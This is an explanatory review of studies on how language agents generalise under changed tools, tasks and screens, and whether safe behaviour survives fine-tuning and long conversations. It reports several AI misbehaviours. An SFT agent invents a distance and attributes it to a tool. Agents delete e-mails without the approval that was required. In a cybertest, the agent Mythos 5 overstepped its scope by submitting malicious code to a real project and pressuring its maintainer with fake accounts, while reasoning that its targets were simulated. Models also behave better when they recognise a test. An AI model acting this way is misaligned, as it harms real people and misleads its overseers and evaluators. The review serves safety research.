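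Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 samples, once with 800 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once with 280 steps of reinforcement learning (RL), and tested it on 880 samples from a separate part of the database. They then changed the user's requests, the tools, the tools' results or the whole domain. Because results stay in the agent's history, even one altered result can affect the rest of a task.

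The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Change | Example | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Padded request | The question sits inside a long, friendly letter | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| New result format | "location is" followed by the coordinates, instead of structured data | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Synonym as tool name | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `lookup_location_latlong` | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
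| Random tool name | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `Tool_c3d8` | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name, new description | The coordinate tool now covers only the Eiffel Tower | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Redirecting error | "Please use the 'lookup_location_latlong' tool instead" | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Empty result | The tool returns nothing, but another tool would work | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| New rule | A discounted ticket costs 0.1 times the full price, not 0.5 | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
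| Reversed tool order | A tool finds the number from the name, not the name from the number | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| New domain | Medical facilities instead of places on a map | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

For most changes to tools and results, Lv and colleagues altered two or three tools one at a time, and the table gives the average. Many tasks do not need the altered tool, so the damage to the tasks that do is greater than these figures show.

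Reversing the order of the tools lowered both fine-tuned agents' scores the most. The RL agent did better than the SFT agent under every other change except padding the request with irrelevant text, which lowered the RL agent's score by 30 points and the SFT agent's by 7.

Random tool names did more harm than synonyms. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which also alters one feature at a time, grades its changes by severity to capture such differences.

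### How SFT and RL agents failed

The RL agent adapted to error messages much better than the SFT agent. In one task, the distance tool returned an error saying that it now required "mode=3". The RL agent repeated the call with the new value, while the SFT agent invented a meaning for mode 3 and looked up an unrelated telephone number. Lv and colleagues also scored how quickly the agents adapted when an error named a replacement tool, where 1 meant adapting at once. Depending on the tool, the RL agent scored between 0.99 and 1.00 and the SFT agent between 0.12 and 0.32. The base model scored between 0.72 and 1.00, so SFT had made the model slower to adapt.

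The SFT agent could also quote a new rule without applying it. In one run, it had to work out a full ticket price from a discounted price of 18.8, with a new discount factor of 0.1. It wrote that 18.8 / 0.1 = 94, although the answer is 188. Dividing by 0.2, the old factor for children's tickets, would give 94.

The SFT and RL agents both handled impossible tasks badly. When the distance tool was unavailable and no other tool could replace it, the SFT agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres and falsely attributed it to the tool. The RL agent recognised the failure but still sometimes proposed "approximately 10000 meters" as an answer. After such fatal errors, the base model refused to answer in 12.2% of cases and the SFT agent in 0.2%.

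Lv and colleagues suggest that the RL agent kept answering because every training task had a solution, so a refusal never earned a reward. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found a similar case in Search-R1, an agent whose RL training never rewarded the answer "unknown". It abstained in under 1% of episodes with unanswerable questions, even when the search tool returned a refusal. The same refusals raised the abstention rate of three other agents from 24.4% to 83.7%. However, two much stronger models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, abstained in only 3.2% of cases, so the problem is not limited to small agents with a simple reward.

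The difference between SFT and RL may come partly from what each agent saw in training. In the SFT demonstrations, every result confirmed the action before it, so the agent could succeed without reading the results closely. The RL agent received error codes whenever its own calls failed.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, found a large difference even without such practice. They tested versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 199 short tasks in which the first tool call always returned an error, such as a timeout, and the agent then had one chance to recover. Based on their published scores, the untrained model succeeded in about 37% of cases, the RL version in 32% and the SFT version in 2%. Without errors, all three succeeded in 60% to 64%. Each task requires only one correct call, so the results don't show how the models would recover during a long task.

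The sandbox results also do not depend on artificial tool responses. Lv and colleagues replaced their distance tool with a live service for driving distances, retrained both agents and found the same pattern of failures.

### Does fine-tuning make agents more fragile?

Lv and colleagues summarise how SFT hurts generalisation using one hard test from each of three groups. The base model lost 29.8%, 8.5% and 8.5% of its accuracy, while the agent after 800 steps of SFT lost 50.4%, 45.3% and 28.0%. Each figure is the drop as a share of that model's own accuracy under familiar conditions.

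In the first test, the ticket-price tool kept its name but had a new description. The base model's accuracy fell from 29.3% to 20.6% and the SFT agent's from 82.3% to 40.8%. The SFT agent lost a larger share of its accuracy, but it still answered about twice as many questions correctly as the base model. A shop would therefore prefer the SFT agent even after this change, unless confident wrong answers were especially harmful.

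The other two comparisons are less certain. The paper describes the second as the redirecting error, but its detailed results for that test show losses of 20% to 23% for the base model and 21% to 41% for the SFT agent, depending on the tool. It describes the third as reversed tool order, but its figures match the detailed results for the new domain. The detailed losses for reversed order are 31.0% for the base model and 51.8% for the SFT agent. The SFT agent still loses more on average in both tests, so the conclusion holds, but the exact figures are doubtful.

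Across the full set of tests, SFT made the agent more fragile mainly where a description, message or rule contradicted its demonstrations. Some other changes affected the base model about as much or more. An empty result reduced the accuracy of the base model, the SFT agent and the RL agent by about a third each. Random tool names reduced the base model's accuracy by 24% and the SFT agent's by 21%. Padded requests reduced the base model's accuracy by more than half and the SFT agent's by only 9%.

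Fine-tuning did the clearest harm on questions with reversed tool order. After 200, 400 and 600 steps of SFT, the agent answered between 13% and 17% of them correctly, compared with 20.2% for the base model. Its accuracy then jumped to 39.7% at 800 steps, which the study does not explain.

Lv and colleagues also conclude that robustness declines as training continues. Their results support this for the RL agent, which kept 89% of its accuracy under changed descriptions after 40 steps but 75% after 280. In the same test, the SFT agent's figure rose from 53% after 200 steps to 61% after 800.

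### Acting without a task

In all these tests, the agent could read what the user wanted. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed that information. They took 400 situations from the middle of runs in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, the household, laboratory and shopping simulators, and replaced the task with "xxxx". The history, current observation and available actions stayed the same. The instructions allowed the model to ask the user a question instead of acting.

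All five models tested often acted even when the user's goal was missing. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Qwen3-8B did so in more than 91% of its responses in each environment. Some models recognised the problem but continued. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing, reasoned that the user probably wanted grey because it had just selected grey curtains, and clicked "buy now".

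This behaviour can be reasonable, because an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a safe can guess the task from its history. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its ALFWorld responses when the history indicated a next step, but in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure. It may have been guessing sensibly, although guessing is riskier when the next step is a purchase.

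A second experiment avoids this objection by giving the agent a complete new task. Liu, Lin and colleagues kept the history and chose the new task so that the next action in the original recording would be wrong. For example, an agent holding a phone stands at a drawer, but its new task is to put the phone in a safe. They checked in the simulator that the new task could still be completed, then measured how often the agent took the recorded action.

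When seven models were fine-tuned with SFT in each of the three environments, the rate of old actions rose in 20 of the 21 combinations, for example from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. Part of the rise could be due to the models learning to write valid actions. But the rate also rose in 20 combinations between step 20 and step 800, when the models had probably already learned the format.

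For one model, Qwen3-4B, the study also measured the effect of RL.

| Environment | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

RL did less harm than SFT in two environments but much more in the third, so its advantage in the map service does not hold for every kind of change.

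Liu, Lin and colleagues suggest that training allows a shortcut. In a recorded purchase, the model can predict the next click by checking the product against the task or by continuing a familiar sequence of clicks. Both methods can predict the recorded click, so training does not favour checking the product. Consistent with this, the models' attention to the words of the task generally fell during training, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention is only indirect evidence, because later parts of the prompt can also carry information about the task.

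Making the agent restate the task before each action did not solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that did this, but its rate of old actions still rose between step 20 and step 800. In one run, the agent correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then it put a phone in the drawer.

### Clicking on a missing button

In *Agent-ScanKit*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar reliance on habit in agents that operate phones, websites and desktop programs from screenshots. They evaluated 18 agents on five benchmarks, then altered the screenshots from steps the agents had performed correctly. In one version they edited out the button the agent should click, and in another they zoomed in on the quarter of the screen that contained it.

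When the button was missing, OS-Genesis-8B still clicked within 50 pixels of the button's original position in 98.7% of cases, and Aguvis-7B did so in 97.2%. For nine other agents of similar size, the figure ranged from 39% to 84%. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as memorisation. However, a person told to press "confirm" might also click where the button should be, because the rest of the screen shows where it belongs.

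Zooming in is a better test, because the button stays visible but moves. The two OS-Genesis agents clicked the old position in 86.0% and 95.6% of cases and almost always failed. This is good evidence that they had learned coordinates instead of looking for the button. The other nine agents clicked the old position in fewer than 6% of cases, yet their success rates still fell by 37 to 62 percentage points. Most of them therefore struggled with the unfamiliar view for some reason other than a memorised position.

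The agents also responded differently to changes in the text. When the researchers replaced the instruction for a step with a different one, GUI-Owl-7B's rate of performing the original action fell by 97.7 points. Aguvis-7B's rate fell by only 6.6 points, so it mostly ignored the new instruction.

RL agents clicked on missing buttons less often on average, but the agents also differ in their base models and data, so these results do not show whether RL makes screen-operating agents more robust. The closest comparison is between two versions of UI-TARS-7B, one trained with SFT and the other with preference optimisation, which the study counts as RL. When the button was edited out, the SFT version clicked its old position in 60.9% of cases and the preference-optimised version in 60.6%. Zooming in lowered their success rates by 36.5 and 37.5 points respectively.

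### How far does training on altered data reach?

If agents fail because their training data never contradicts their habits, adding examples that do should help. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the SFT data by inserting unexpected results and showing the agent how to recover, inserting fatal errors followed by a refusal, and rewording the names and descriptions of tools. The table shows the loss of accuracy in their three summary tests and the refusal rate after fatal errors, all after 800 steps of SFT.

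| Training data | New description | Redirecting error | Third test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.4% | 45.3% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| With all three alterations | 4.1% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 99.6% |
| With unexpected results only | 30.1% | 3.2% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| With fatal errors only | 38.9% | 36.5% | 31.7% | 99.2% |
| With reworded tools only | 14.9% | 34.2% | 10.6% | 2.1% |

Demonstrations of recovery were enough to teach the SFT agent to follow redirecting errors, and the improvement was large. Its earlier failure therefore came mostly from the lack of such demonstrations, not from imitation itself.

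But each alteration mainly repaired the failures that it resembled. Only training on fatal errors taught the agent to refuse, and it had little effect on how the agent handled redirecting errors. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the specific variations in the test, but both training and test include redirecting errors, fatal errors and reworded tools. The third test probably fits this pattern too. If its figures come from the new domain, as they appear to, the agent faced twelve renamed tools with the same underlying structure as before. In that case, the study has not shown that altered data helps with reversed tool order, the hardest change.

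Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tested more directly how far such training generalises by leaving out whole kinds of change. They trained their 3-billion-parameter model by RL on data with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no failing tools. When its first call failed, the model then succeeded in 41% of cases, compared with 32% after ordinary RL and 37% for the untrained model. About half of the gain over ordinary RL therefore only brought the model back to its untrained rate. The agent also gave up less often after an error, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of retrying.

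A second comparison tested agents on misleading information about tools, such as a slow tool whose name suggests speed. Success rose from 18.8% to 23.0% when training included only other kinds of change, and to 30.3% when it also included this kind. Training on other changes alone thus brought a little over a third of the benefit.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested the reverse, whether a robot's robustness to a familiar kind of change carries over to unfamiliar tasks. The result depended on the kind of change. After the robot was trained on eight tasks, its robustness on new tasks was 91.7% for changes in its own state but 20.8% for changes in the camera's calibration.

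Liu, Lin and colleagues tried a repair that targets the shortcut itself. For each demonstrated response, they calculate the model's loss, the average −log π of its tokens, under the original task and under a similar but different task. The ratio

ρ = loss under the other task / loss under the original task

is high when the response fits only the original task. Training adds a penalty whenever ρ falls below its starting value ρ_0:

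penalty = max(0, log ρ_0 − log ρ)

Suppose the two losses start at 1.0 and 0.5, so ρ_0 is 2. If training lowers them to 0.3 and 0.2, the model predicts the response better, but ρ falls to 1.5 and the penalty is 0.29. The model can avoid the penalty only if its prediction still depends on the task.

This method made agents take old actions less often after the task changed. It also improved success in ordinary runs, without a task swap, on kinds of task left out of training. Averaged over the three environments and three training runs, success on these tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the other task at random brought almost no improvement. A related method for RL raised Qwen3-4B's success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 46.7% to 59.4%, with gains of about four points in each of the other two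 environments.

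## Does safe behaviour generalise as well as the ability to do the task?

Safe behaviour often generalises less well than the ability to do the task. In several experiments, agents kept most of their ability on new tasks or in longer conversations but broke safety rules more often. The main exception is an experiment that used the same kind of task for the safety training and the training that followed it.

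Slutzky and colleagues argue that more training on a limited set of tasks may not close this gap. They propose that the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complex way than the most effective way does, so examples from some tasks give less information about how to do others safely.

### Why safe actions may be harder to predict

If a drone is flying to a target across an open field, moving the target by one metre shifts the best route slightly. If the field contains a wall that the drone must not touch, the same move can switch the best route from the left of the wall to the right.

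The Lipschitz constant measures this kind of sensitivity. For a function f, it is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it:

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs of different inputs x and y

The function f(x) = 3x, for example, has a constant of 3. Suppose an agent has learned exactly the right response to one task and then gets a new task 0.1 away. If the constant is 1, the right response to the new task is at most 0.1 away from the one it learned. If the constant is 20, it can be up to 2 away, so the agent needs training tasks that are closer together to be as accurate.

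Slutzky and colleagues compared the two constants for linear control, a classical problem in engineering. In its simplest version, the state is a single number x, such as the difference between a room's temperature and the desired one. It changes according to

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·u_t + d·w_t

where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance from outside. The reward at each step is −q·x² − r·u², which penalises both deviations and effort. The task is the number q, which sets how much deviations matter. The best action is always a fixed multiple of the state, u = K(q)·x. The ordinary controller maximises the average reward under random disturbances. The safe controller maximises the reward under the worst disturbances whose total size stays within a limit.

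For this one-dimensional version, their theorem becomes

Lip(K_safe) ≥ Lip(K_ordinary) / (|a| × (2 + 4b²/r))

With b = r = 1, the divisor is 6|a|. If a is 0.01, the safe controller is at least 16.7 times as sensitive to the task as the ordinary one. If a is 0.1, it is at least 1.7 times as sensitive. If a is 0.2, the lower bound is 0.83, so the theorem no longer establishes which controller is more sensitive.

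The proof also needs three conditions. The first is that the system settles quickly without any action. With b = r = 1, |a| must be below 0.26, so about three quarters of any deviation must disappear at each step. The second applies to systems with several dimensions and lets the problem split into independent one-dimensional ones. The third excludes certain degenerate cases. When Slutzky and colleagues estimated the constants for randomly generated four-dimensional systems, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even when they dropped these conditions.

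Some of the largest ratios arise because the ordinary controller hardly depends on the task. In the example, the ordinary controller's constant is at most 0.06 when a is 0.01. The system then almost corrects itself, so it needs little control unless the controller is designed for the worst disturbances.

### Imitating safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues tested whether the difference affects learning by training students to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They then measured how far each student's actions differed from its teacher's on new runs of the training tasks and on unseen tasks. The units of these errors differ between settings, so the errors are comparable only within the same setting.

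| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control, limited data | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Copes with disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

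The quadcopter is a simulated four-rotor aircraft with two seconds to fly to a target. The student, a small neural network, trained on 30 targets and was tested on ten new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and the other had learned to cope with forces of up to a fifth of the aircraft's weight. An error of 145 in the table means the student's action typically differed from the teacher's by about 12% of its size. With the unsafe teacher, the difference was about 5%.

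The customer-records experiment is closest to the shop. The student was a one-billion-parameter language model that filled in forms in a simulated web browser, and the teacher was GPT-5.2. Each task was a type of request, such as creating an account with a name, telephone number and state. The student trained on 24 of the 30 types and was tested on the other six. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as notifying the user immediately before saving personal data and warning the user before entering a telephone number that did not have ten digits. On new types of task, the student's error in imitating the unsafe teacher hardly rose, but its error in imitating the safe teacher rose by 9.4 percentage points.

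That rise may overstate the loss of safety. An action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's character by character, so a correct warning in different words was an error. The safe teacher's recorded runs contained 324 more actions than the unsafe teacher's, about 12% of the total, because the rules required extra steps. If the student failed to reproduce the exact text of most of these extra messages on new tasks, that alone could account for the gap. Counting how often the student broke each rule would show how much safety was lost.

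The students also had to infer the rules from demonstrations. The language model never received the seven rules in its prompt, and the quadcopter's network received the quadcopter's state and the target but no map of the cubes. A new target may require a detour around a cube that no training flight came near. The student then has no information about where that cube is, whether the safe route is simple or complex.

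Finally, all these errors are measured on single actions in situations from the teacher's runs, so they do not account for policy-induced shift or measure how often a student would have entered a forbidden zone.

### What linear control can tell us about language agents

The linear-control result shows that safety can be harder to generalise even when the agent has learned every training task perfectly, but it does not show that this must happen in a language agent. Slutzky and colleagues give some of the reasons. Their theorem covers only disturbances, not forbidden states, and it uses the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for the difficulty of generalising.

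Applying the constant to language also requires a distance between tasks. The distance between two values of q is obvious, but the distance between two customer requests depends on how the model represents them. "Send the lamp to my new address" and "send the lamp to my sister's address" differ by a few words and lead to the same tool call, yet a shop might allow the first after a password check and require the account holder's written consent for the second. If an agent represented both simply as changes of address, the safe response would be hard to predict. If it represented who would receive the goods, the two requests would be far apart and the rule would be simple. Slutzky and colleagues suggest learning such representations, and large language models may already have some of them from pretraining.

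A language agent can also usually read its rules, since the shop puts them at the start of every prompt. The theory therefore applies better to safe habits that an agent learns from examples than to rules it can read.

### Harmless training data and harmful requests

Most developers start with a model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests in chat, then fine-tune it on data unrelated to safety. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, checked whether such models still refuse after fine-tuning. They trained models by SFT on harmless demonstrations of either web browsing or programming, then tested them on harmless and harmful tasks of the same kind. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning.

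| Kind of task | Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Web | GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Web | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Code | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| Code | GLM-4-9B | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
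| Code | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Code | Gemini-2.0-flash | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

The agents completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning in all eight cases. Hahm and colleagues call this misalignment, but the refusal rates suggest two different causes. Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmful web tasks after training than before, yet it also completed more. Before training, it had failed at most of these tasks without refusing them, so the increase came mainly from its becoming better at using websites.

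Llama completed more harmful web tasks after training both because it became more capable and because it refused fewer of them. Before training, it completed about 35% of the harmful tasks it did not refuse, and afterwards about 67%. If its refusal rate had stayed at 31.8%, the greater ability alone would have raised harmful completions from 23.8% to about 46%. The fall in refusals accounts for the remaining 16 points. This calculation assumes that the refused tasks were as easy as the others.

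The exact figures for Llama are uncertain. A second table in the paper, for what appears to be the same web agent, gives 76.2% harmful completions and no refusals, though the direction of the change is the same.

Fine-tuning seems to reduce refusals largely by changing the first few words of a response. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". The demonstrations contained no refusals, and after training the model gave high probability to opening words that start a task. When Hahm and colleagues forced each response to begin with "I can't", the agent refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Better opening phrases, found by an automatic search, raised refusals substantially with little loss of performance. The model could therefore still refuse but rarely began to, much as agents trained only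 on solvable tasks kept giving answers to impossible ones.

### When safety training lasts

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected a similar loss but did not find it. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. Refusing would not help the patient and guessing could be dangerous, so a safe agent checks the records or asks the user.

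Language models scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The four models that Plaut planned to train were unsafe even before that training, and one of the two graders gave them safety scores between 1.39 and 1.74. When asked to increase the dose, Qwen2.5-7B simply chose 1,500 milligrams. The safety training done by the models' developers had apparently not carried over to these tasks.

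Plaut therefore trained the models on safety first and on helpfulness second. Both stages used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model two runs of the same task and makes the preferred one more likely. Persistence measures how much of the safety gain remained:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

Here S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. For example, if these scores were 2.5, 1.5 and 2.34, persistence would be 0.84. The average persistence in the experiments was also 0.84, at both training strengths Plaut tried, and it ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 for individual models. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived the safety training.

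Hahm and colleagues tested safety by measuring whether an agent carries out harmful requests, while Plaut mostly measured whether it takes care with legitimate ones. An agent could learn to take care, such as by checking a patient's records, and still help a user share files illegally.

The two studies also differ in where the model learned its safe behaviour. In the first, the refusals came from the developers' earlier training, and the study tested whether they carried over to agent tasks. In the second, the model was trained to be cautious on 72 ToolEmu tasks, then trained to be helpful on the same 72, and tested on the other 72, which were new to it but came from the same source. The 84% therefore shows that safe behaviour can survive further training, but not that it carries over to unfamiliar conditions.

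The later training may have been weaker in the second study. It raised helpfulness only slightly in models that had already had safety training, and Plaut could not rule out that this stage was ineffective for some unrelated reason. DPO also penalises large departures from the starting model, although the same penalty did not prevent the first stage from having a large effect. Hahm and colleagues' fine-tuning taught several models to do tasks they had mostly failed before, which probably changed their behaviour more.

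The results are compatible if safety lasts better when the model learns it in the setting where it will act. A direct test would be to fine-tune Plaut's safety-trained models on the harmless web and programming data, and run both kinds of safety test before and after. This would also show whether caution with legitimate requests makes an agent more likely to refuse harmful ones.

### Failures after a safe start

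A short test can miss unsafe behaviour that depends on earlier events in a conversation. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such cases. It contains 35 scenarios from seven fields, including finance and software operations, and its conversations last 14.7 turns on average. A language model plays the user, who may be honest or try to manipulate the agent. In one scenario, the user first asks for a summary of an internal sales report, which is allowed. Later the user asks for individual customers' records, claims a manager has approved this and tells the agent to send them outside the company.

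The benchmark distinguishes five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, refusal of a permitted task, and runs that are inconclusive because of technical problems. Grading is based on what the agent did with its tools, so an agent that promises not to send the records and then sends them fails.

Asif and colleagues found that some agents acted safely for several turns before they broke a rule. Among 13 models, the rate of unsafe completion ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. The models with the most unsafe completions also tended to refuse the most permitted tasks. The over-refusal rate was 33% for Mistral Large 3 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The weaker models therefore often could not tell which actions the rules allowed, as well as being too willing to act.

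Plaut found the opposite pattern when training individual models. The safer a version became, the less helpful it was, and training on both goals at once did not remove the trade-off. Differences between models may mostly reflect how well they understand a situation, while this kind of training mainly changes how readily a model acts.

Long conversations with a manipulative user also give that user more attempts, so they cannot show whether length itself is a problem. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, removed the manipulation. In their main example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything, and the agent complies. After many harmless exchanges about other matters, the user asks it to continue with the inbox, and it starts deleting e-mails without asking, even though the rule still applies and is still in the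 conversation history.

They tested 103 such scenarios in four versions, with a short or long history and with the rule either repeated in the latest request or stated only earlier in the conversation. The table shows how often each model completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short, repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
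| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5 behaved less safely only when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. Its ability to do the task was unaffected. In long conversations, it completed 89.7% of tasks, safely or not, when the user repeated the rule and 88.7% when the user did not. Almost all of the drop in safe completions was matched by a rise in unsafe ones, so a test that scored only whether the inbox was clean would have found almost no difference.

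Shen and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts only cases where the same model completed the task safely with the rule repeated and unsafely without it. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). Llama-3.1-8B had a lower rate, 8.5%, but only because it seldom completed tasks safely even with the rule repeated, doing so in 13.0% of tasks with a long history.

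These models were not fine-tuned for the scenarios, so the results reflect the length of the history rather than a mismatch with training data. A fine-tuned agent could have both problems, especially if its training conversations were short.

The risk of a violation can also accumulate over a long deployment. Shen and colleagues prove that if the chance of a violation is at least ε at each of n opportunities, given that none has happened yet, then the chance of at least one is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n, even if the opportunities are not independent. With ε = 11.5% and ten opportunities, this lower bound is 71%. However, the measured 11.5% is an average over scenarios, while the proof requires a minimum that holds at every opportunity. If an agent always failed in 11.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, repeating one scenario ten times would add no risk. A violation is also not inevitable in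 the long run if its chance shrinks fast enough. For example, if the chances at successive opportunities are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, the chance of ever having a violation is at most 10%.

### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test deliberately allowed internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's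 maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that the incident caused no real-world harm.

During that run, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters. If it really believed this, evidence to the contrary should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers stopped the replay just before the malicious submission and replaced the history with a summary, as agents commonly do on long tasks. The summary included up to 16 inserted pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The researchers then let the model continue and, separately, asked it whether continuing would be harmful and out of scope.

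After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 insertions. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs. The direct prohibition worked much better than facts from which the model could have concluded that it shouldn't attack.

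Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

One possible explanation is that the models' safety training generalised well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this plausible but could not check it without details of the training. Another is that the question prompts the model to think about harm. Each model explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in between 11% and 57% of its runs with an attack. Both explanations imply that a tester cannot learn how an agent will act by asking it.

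When Mythos 5 did consider who its target was, it often reasoned badly. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been confused, it would probably have made errors in both directions. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and warn that it could mislead a monitor that relies on the model's explanations of its actions.

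### When models recognise a test

The replay was a simulation, so any model that suspected it was in one was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

Recognising that a scenario is artificial can bias the result in either direction, because a model may attack more freely if it concludes that nobody real is involved, or behave better if it concludes that someone is testing its alignment. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, was the only one of the seven models that never attacked in the replay, but it also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The researchers think that this explains part of the improvement. They found a similar increase in awareness among newer Anthropic models in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios.

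An agent can appear safer only because it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 20% of all other runs. If it recognises half of all tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 10%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, even though its behaviour outside tests has not changed.

Out-of-distribution tests may be especially easy for an agent to recognise as tests. An invented shop with random tool names looks less like a working business than the software the agent trained on. If the agent behaves well there, its good behaviour may have generalised, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Reading the agent's reasoning helps to tell which, but an agent can recognise a test without writing that down. Comparing the runs in which it mentions a test with the other runs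 is not conclusive either, because the scenarios that make it suspicious may also differ in other ways.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that real people were simulated.

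## How should training and test material be separated?

Testers should decide what they want a score to show and choose what to keep out of training accordingly. If it should show how well an agent works with unfamiliar tools, no training example should use any of the tools in the test. A test of service to new customers likewise requires leaving out every example that involves the test customers.

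### From a claim to a split

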